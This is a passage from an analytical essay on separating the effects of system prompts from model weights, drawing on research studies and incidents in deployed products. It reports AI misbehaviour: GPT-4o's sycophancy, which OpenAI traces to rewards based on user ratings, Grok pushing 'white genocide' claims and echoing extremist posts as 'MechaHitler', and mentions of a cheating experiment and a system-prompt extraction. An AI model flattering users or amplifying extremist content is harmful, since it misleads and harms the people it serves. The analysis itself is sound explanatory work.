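| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The model accounts for only 3% of the variance, even though model B is completely rigid. The persona and the interaction between model and persona account for 48% each. The model's share is small because it depends on each model's average over all personas, where model A's opposite shifts mostly cancel out, so rigidity appears mainly in the interaction.

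In the real data, the interaction is only 5–8%, which is the evidence that all seven models followed their personas, something the design did not guarantee. The model's share of under 3%, however, depends on the design, because opposed personas pull each model's average towards the middle and the wide spread between personas enlarges the total used to calculate that share.

Bućan and colleagues also describe an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) that found the opposite. It tested 26 models on three psychological questionnaires, keeping the persona fixed and varying only the questionnaires' wording. The choice of model accounted for over 90% of the variance. Bućan and colleagues attribute the different results to the studies' different designs, and their own figures support this explanation. If we compare their seven models under one persona at a time, the choice of model accounts for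 about 92% of the remaining variance on the economic scale and 84% on the society scale. These shares include both differences in the models' average positions and differences in how the models respond to each persona. The rest is variation between repeated runs.

The seven models also behaved very differently without a persona. Qwen3.6 Max gave the neutral answer to 81.6% of the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 6.4%. A user who never sets a persona would notice this difference, even though the choice of model explains very little of the variance in the whole experiment.

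### Whether the prompt mentions the behaviour

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of prompt had a large effect on the originality of models' ideas but almost none on fluency, the number of ideas they listed. Twelve models each received ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, 100 times per prompt and without a system prompt. An automatic scorer rated the ideas for originality.

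| Outcome | Prompt | Model | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 36% | 41% | 12% | 11% |
| Fluency | 4% | 51% | 11% | 34% |

Several prompts asked for original ideas, and one told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. None asked for more ideas, so the number depended mainly on the model. GPT-5.1 averaged more than 150 ideas per response, and Gemini 3 Pro about 14. An instruction such as "give exactly 20 ideas" would presumably have raised the prompt's share of fluency well above 4%, so prompts may still be able to control length.

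The ten prompts also mixed minor rewordings with more substantive changes. Four only changed the baseline's phrasing, layout or order, or added spelling mistakes, and their outputs scored about the same for originality as the baseline's. The creative persona, a prompt listing fields to draw on and a prompt warning against generic ideas all raised originality. If Haase and colleagues had tested only the rewordings, the prompt's 36% share would probably have been close to zero.

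The creative persona also widened the differences between models. Grok 4.1 ranked first with that prompt and as low as eleventh with others, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second. A ranking based on one prompt would therefore be much more reliable for Gemini than for Grok. These results all concern one object. Each model ran with its provider's default settings, so the share attributed to the model includes the effects of those settings.

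Personas sometimes have small effects. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested personas of fictional police officers in workplace scenarios, with results mainly from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. In each scenario, the model chose among six reasonable actions, each representing one personality trait. Average persona effects explained 3.8% of the variance and the scenario explained 38.9%. The other 57.3% was unexplained.

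Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result differs from the 88–93% for political personas. The officers had different temperaments but the same profession, so no two were as far apart as a socialist and a free-marketeer. In the political study, the researchers also combined 70 answers into one score per scale, which removed the variation between questions. In the police study, variation between scenarios was included and made up more than a third of the total.

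The 3.8% also counts only a persona's average effect over all scenarios. If a timid officer and an aggressive one chose the same action when filing a report but different ones at an armed robbery, much of that difference would fall into the unexplained 57.3%. Chance probably accounts for little of that 57.3%, because repeated runs gave almost identical distributions of choices. Some personas clearly had strong effects, such as the "Avoider" officers, who chose the honest and humble action far less often than the model did without a persona. Yost and colleagues had no comparable measure of the model's share, so their result can't show that models matter more than personas.

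### Rewording without changing the meaning

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on rewording. It altered the questions in standard tests of knowledge and reasoning without changing the right answers. Of the altered questions checked, 99.8% still contained all the information needed. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six tests.

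| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the worst version, so a typical rewording would lower the score less. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and more reasoning might have made it more robust. In a separate test, letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

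Romanou and colleagues attribute to rewording about half of the variance in results for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. These shares are much larger than one would expect from the losses in accuracy. The calculation separates how much each model's right and wrong answers vary between questions from how much they vary between versions of the same question. A rewording that makes ten answers wrong and ten others right leaves accuracy the same but adds to the variance.

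The shares are also upper limits. Each model answered each version only once, so the calculation counts chance differences between runs as effects of rewording. The same problem affects the finding that a single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, since models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance.

The low figures for paraphrasing are more relevant to comparing agents than the figures for typos, because developers proofread their system prompts, so spelling mistakes don't explain the differences between two products' prompts. But the study measured only whether answers were correct, and a paraphrase could still affect how an agent behaves, such as how readily it asks for permission.

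### Percentages of different totals

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) shows that how important a prompt appears can depend on the total its effect is compared with. In the study, 11 models wrote about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request, making about 74,000 passages in all. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the same model's passages for and against the position.

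Only 12% of the variance between individual passages depended on the language, topic or model. The other 88% was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic 12%, topic for 26% and the model for 12%. Language therefore explained about 7% of the total variance, and the model about 1%.

Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the 88% to the wording of the request, because each of the ten neutral passages came from a different prompt. Random sampling contributes little, since rerunning five of the models at temperature 0 only lowered the share within combinations from 87.3% to 86.8%. However, the ten prompts also differed in content. One might request a news article about limiting climate change, and another a report on its economic effects. Scoring errors also contribute, as the automatic scores for single passages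 correlated at 0.34 with human ratings, compared with 0.64 between two human raters. The 88% is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the prompt's content and wording.

The 62% measures the effect of the particular translations as well as the effect of language. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases used in the prompts once for each language, and a different translation might have given different results.

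*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports an even larger percentage, again of only part of the variance. Hung used five question formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, losing memory between conversations and keeping human oversight. One format offered a choice between two outcomes, and another asked the model to predict its own choice. Two tested how severe a penalty had to become, in numbers or in words, before the model gave up points in a game. The fifth asked how much of one outcome was worth a given amount of another.

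In the main result, 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's changes with the question format. The table shows this figure alongside those for language.

| What changed | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 62% | Systematic variance between combinations |
| Language | 7% | All variance between passages |
| Question format, through its effect on how models differ | 87.6% | Variance in how models' rankings of outcomes differ |
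| Question format, through its effect on how models differ | 18.6% | All variance in the scores |

Differences between models that stayed the same in every format made up only 2.7% of the total variance. The 87.6% comes from comparing 18.6% with 2.7%, so it doesn't mean that the question format explains 87.6% of what models say. The analysis also can't measure the model's overall effect, because Hung put each model's scores in each format on the same scale, which set the differences between the models' averages to zero. Hung also excluded Claude, Llama and Hermes because too many of their answers were unusable.

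The result is still well above chance, since the same calculation gave 27.8% on average in simulated data where the format had no effect. But changing the format alters more than rewording does, because the model has to do a different task. The two formats based on choosing between outcomes produced almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.99. Results from choosing between outcomes had a correlation of −0.29 with results from weighing them against costs described in words, although Hung notes that an error in the direction of one scale could explain the negative sign.

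Some preferences were much more stable than others, so a single percentage for "preferences" would hide the variation. Differences between models in how they viewed human oversight persisted across formats, with a reliability of 0.89. Differences in how they viewed the deletion of their weights had a reliability of zero.

Hung also cites work by Trhlik and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to testing a change of system prompt. When they varied the models' deployment context, the rates at which models traded one outcome against another changed by a median factor of 2.47. This shift is substantial, but it is in stated preferences rather than in what agents did.

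### Which change resembles the difference between two products

The system prompts of two coding agents differ much less than those of opposed political personas, because both present the model as an assistant for programmers. They differ mainly in policy, which is a larger difference than rewording. For example, Claude Code's prompt encourages the model to ask for clarification, one version of Codex's prompt banned committing code, and OpenCode limits answer length for some models but not others.

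The likely effect depends on what the two prompts say about the behaviour. If one prompt contains an absolute rule and the other doesn't, the forum study's always-decline policy is a reasonable comparison, and most models will probably obey the rule. If the instruction leaves room for judgement, the conditional policy is a better comparison. Its effect ranged from zero to 40 points across models, so results from one model would be a poor guide to another.

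The fluency result suggests that the model will matter more when neither prompt mentions a behaviour. Refusals of harmful requests may be an example, since the coding agents' prompts studied by Barbaste and colleagues give no explicit instructions about them. Still, prompts can have unintended effects. Haase and colleagues found that telling models to avoid titles and colons made their ideas more repetitive. In a follow-up experiment, Bućan and colleagues used personas that stated views only on economics and government, but each model's score on the society scale still varied by 32 to 62 points between personas.

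None of these studies measured how much of an agent's behaviour over a full task depends on a real product's system prompt. The forum study used two real coding agents but tested short policies and single replies. SchemeArena and Kouremetis's cheating experiment recorded agents' actions and found large effects, but they added instructions aimed directly at the behaviour they measured. Breunig and his co-author swapped two real products' prompts but did not report how often the behaviour changed. Anyone who applies a figure such as 90% or 3% to a coding agent is therefore extrapolating from questionnaires, writing tasks or forum replies.

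## What prompt changes and incidents in deployed products show

Users of a closed product don't control its prompt, so they can't run prompt swaps or ablations. But they can observe how the product's behavior changes when the company updates it. An update that changes only the prompt or only the model works as an unplanned experiment.

### Before-and-after comparisons

When a company edits a prompt and keeps the weights, the change in behaviour estimates the prompt's effect on that model, Y(A, new prompt) − Y(A, old prompt). When it replaces the model and keeps the prompt, the change estimates the model's effect under that prompt, Y(new model, a) − Y(old model, a). Measuring how the two effects interact requires data from both models under both prompts, and a product may never run in all four combinations.

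Behaviour can also shift for reasons unrelated to a prompt change, so a second product without the change is a useful comparison. In this hypothetical example, a company edits one product's prompt while another product keeps running the same model with its old prompt. The rates measure how often each product deletes files without asking.

| | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with the edited prompt | 40% | 15% | −25 points |
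| Product without the edit | 38% | 33% | −5 points |

The estimated effect of the edit is −25 − (−5) = −20 points. Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. With 200 independent runs per rate, the margin of error is ±13 points. An interaction has about the same margin because it also combines four rates.

The estimate is valid only if the tasks and users are comparable before and after the prompt change. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) studies a career-reflection agent whose developers rewrote the prompt between two trials but kept the same model. The new prompt asked for shorter replies and less automatic agreement, but the second trial also had different participants, so the paper treats differences in the agent's behaviour as purely descriptive.

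The comparison also requires that both products would have changed by the same amount without the edit. That would not be true if the company edited the prompt because of an unusually bad week, since the rate would probably have fallen the next week anyway. Finally, nothing else about the edited product can have changed at the same time.

Claude Code broke that last condition in spring 2026, when users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

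| Change | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| System prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April |

None of these changed the weights, but users could easily have concluded that the model had gotten worse. Anthropic says the API was unaffected, so someone who ran the same tasks every day through both the API and Claude Code might have seen only Claude Code get worse, which would have suggested that the weights weren't the cause. But this comparison could not have separated the effects of the first two problems while they overlapped.

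### Changes that companies don't announce

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics from 0 to 100. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's answers on the web ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. About a week later, almost all were between 70 and 75, and the average was 71.0. The average through the API was 24.8 both times.

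Between the two rounds, Elon Musk reposted a claim that xAI had updated Grok's system prompts. The steady API result fits that explanation because it suggests Grok 4 itself had not changed. However, a different model, Grok 4 Fast, scored 70.0 through the API later that month, so xAI may instead have switched web users to that model. Running both models with the old and new web prompts would show whether the prompt, the model or the combination produced the higher score.

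More frequent measurements can date a change precisely. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days. On six of those days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual, and its comments were 16% longer on average. On 22 September, in the middle of this period, both returned to normal. The two changes started and stopped together, which suggests more strongly than either change alone that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration on those six days.

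Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At maximum effort, it scored 14.3% of presidential actions as zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before the release. Vasilyev could not explain the shift. Anthropic's published prompt did not change during the month, but the company also uses unpublished versions, so the prompt may still have changed.

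### Flattery in ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the order of events, during which the product ran with several combinations of weights and prompt.

| Period | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Old | Old |
| 25 April to late on 27 April | New | Apparently old |
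| Late on 27 April to the start of the rollback on 28 April | New | Edited to discourage flattery |
| During the rollback, which took about a day | Mixture of new and old | Edited |

The flattery began when the weights changed, apparently under the same prompt, so the timing suggests that training caused it. It is less clear what ended it. OpenAI says the prompt edit quickly reduced much of the harm, but the rollback followed within a day, so outsiders had little time to observe the effect of the edit alone.

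Many observers first blamed the prompt, partly because an OpenAI employee had posted that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A hacker called Pliny the Liberator extracted the prompts from before and after the fix, and Fortune (2025) also covered the comparison. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, singled out the line "Try to match the user's vibe" in the old prompt. The new prompt omitted that line and told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" line was not the cause, and that other observers had reported it had been in the prompt for much longer.

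Observers had compared the prompt used during the flattery with the prompt used after the fix. This shows how OpenAI tried to stop the behaviour, but to find out whether a prompt edit started it, they needed the prompt from before 24 April. A line already in that earlier prompt cannot by itself explain why the flattery began, although the new model may have followed it more literally than its predecessor did.

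The explanation of what went wrong in training depends on OpenAI's own statements. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, which OpenAI calls an early assessment, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Only OpenAI could test this, by repeating the training without each change.

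Separating the effects of the weights and the prompt would have been much easier. OpenAI could have run the old and new models with both the old and edited prompts on the same requests, then graded the answers for flattery. It had some of the data, because it had given the new model to a small group of users before the launch and compared their reactions with other users'. But it measured ratings, preferences and usage, and people liked the flattering model. If both groups had the same system prompt, grading their conversations for flattery would have measured the effect of the new weights before the launch.

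### Grok's prompt changes

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

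Grok's sudden focus on one topic, which ended within hours, looks much more like the effect of an inserted instruction than of ordinary retraining. But outsiders have only xAI's word for who made the edit and what it contained, because xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub only after the incident. The edit also may not explain other behaviour from the same week. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI did not clarify whether it was also behind Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll. xAI could have settled whether the edit caused each behaviour by rerunning the same posts with and without the inserted text.

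In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that an update to code upstream of the model had added obsolete instructions to Grok's input, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours. xAI reports that it ran several ablations and identified three responsible lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post and reply like a human. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to go along with extremist posts in the same thread.

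Willison had initially suspected a line in xAI's published prompts that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The lines xAI later named were not in those prompts, so anyone searching them for the cause could at best find a different line that seemed plausible.

Willison also relays the programmer Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt edit does not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's approach to safety must share the blame. This is compatible with xAI's account, because removing the lines from Grok's prompt shows how they affect Grok, but not whether they would affect another model the same way. To find out, xAI or anyone else with the full prompt could give it to several models along with the same threads from X. The test needs the threads because, according to xAI, the lines caused the problem by making Grok imitate what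 other users had written. xAI published no rates from its ablations, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed.

The New York Times ran a more controlled test of Grok's politics, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through the API, using system prompts that xAI had deployed on different dates. Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right with the prompts in use by 11 July, but its answers on social issues such as abortion still leaned left. A version without xAI's editorial instructions gave more neutral answers.

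If the reporters used the same model throughout, their test is an ablation rather than just a before-and-after comparison, and it is good evidence that the prompts could shift Grok's answers. It is weaker evidence of what X users saw at the time, because the model and prompts in the test may have differed from those on X. xAI released Grok 4 on about 9 July, in the middle of the period, and the prompts xAI published had omitted the lines it blamed for the worst incident.

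### Why OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins

On 28 April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the ban on mentioning goblins and other creatures in Codex's prompt for GPT-5.5. OpenAI published an explanation the next day, *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1's release, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before. OpenAI investigated a further increase with GPT-5.4 and found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional system prompt that asked for playful language, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

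That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT, which suggests that the prompt caused them. Some of the gap could come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about goblins more often themselves. But OpenAI also reports that creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when it retired the personality in mid-March, so the prompt did contribute. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet OpenAI found that it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without it, so something other than the Nerdy prompt must have caused that increase.

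OpenAI traces the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to training. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own answers reinforced the habit, and it found many creature words in the data used to train GPT-5.5.

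Outsiders can't check these figures. The parallel rise is also indirect evidence, because something else in training could have increased mentions with and without the prompt. Training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would be a direct test. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if later models lose the habit, that alone won't show which measure worked.

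Outsiders can, however, test the Codex instruction, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. Suppose GPT-5.5 mentions creatures in 5% of answers without the instruction and 0.1% with it. The instruction would then explain the 4.9-point drop, but not the original 5% rate, which could come from the weights, another part of the prompt or the tools. Running GPT-5.5 with a short common prompt would show whether the rest of Codex's prompt makes such mentions more frequent.

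A prompt edit can suppress a behaviour whatever its origin, so a successful fix doesn't show that the prompt caused the problem. The ban on flattery in ChatGPT's prompt reduced a behaviour that OpenAI attributes to training. In July 2025, xAI discovered that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Elon Musk or the company had said. xAI attributed both behaviours to the way the model reasoned and used search, but responded by adding lines to the prompts, including one requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" (Willison, 2025).

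A prohibition may hint that the model once misbehaved, but it may also be a precaution against something that never happened.

### From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 with a new system prompt for its chat product, Claude.ai. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the published text with the prompt for Opus 4.6. Several edits concern things a user would notice.

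| Behaviour | Edit to the prompt | What may have changed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions before starting | New instruction to make an attempt if only minor details are missing | Training may have made it readier to start |
| Length of answers | New instruction to be concise | Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as more verbose |
| Saying "genuinely" or "honestly" | Ban removed | Willison presumes it no longer overuses them |
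| Naming the US president | Statement that Donald Trump is president removed | Its reliable knowledge extends to January 2026 |

Comparing the two versions in Claude.ai measures Y(4.7, new prompt) − Y(4.6, old prompt), which combines the effects of the prompt and the model. If Opus 4.7 asks fewer questions, the cause could be the new instruction, the training, or both. The prompt and the model affect answer length in opposite directions, so answers of equal length could hide two large effects. Both versions can name the president correctly, one because of its prompt and the other because of its weights.

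An outsider with API access to both models could run each model with each published prompt. The results would only approximate Claude.ai's behavior, because Anthropic does not publish the tool descriptions, which may also have changed.

Anthropic made a similar comparison for one line in Claude Code's system prompt. On the day it released Opus 4.7, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Its tests before the release had found no harm. Anthropic later removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the new weights did not cause the drop. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and a single bad result among many evaluations could be chance, but a similar drop in both models makes that less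 likely.

A programmer who switched to Opus 4.7 that day and got worse code could easily have blamed the new model. One who stayed with Opus 4.6 would have had a better before-and-after comparison, because the prompt changed while the weights stayed the same. Even that comparison would not have isolated the effect of the length limits, since Anthropic made other prompt changes at the same time.

### A user's own prompt

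Users can create the same confusion themselves. *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* describes a man who complained about Claude's copyediting after pasting in an old ChatGPT prompt that made Claude say almost nothing. Gwern Branwen, who wrote the page, discovered the cause only because he doubted the complaint and investigated.

Even if ChatGPT had edited well with the same prompt, the user could have concluded only that Claude did worse with that prompt, not that it couldn't copyedit. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) warns that users may mistake the effects of a system prompt for inherent traits of the model. That mistake is hard to detect when companies hide their prompts, but this user could read and delete his instructions. Branwen reproduces neither the prompt nor Claude's replies, so readers cannot verify his diagnosis. The user could have tested it by submitting the same blog post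 a few times with the prompt and a few times without it.
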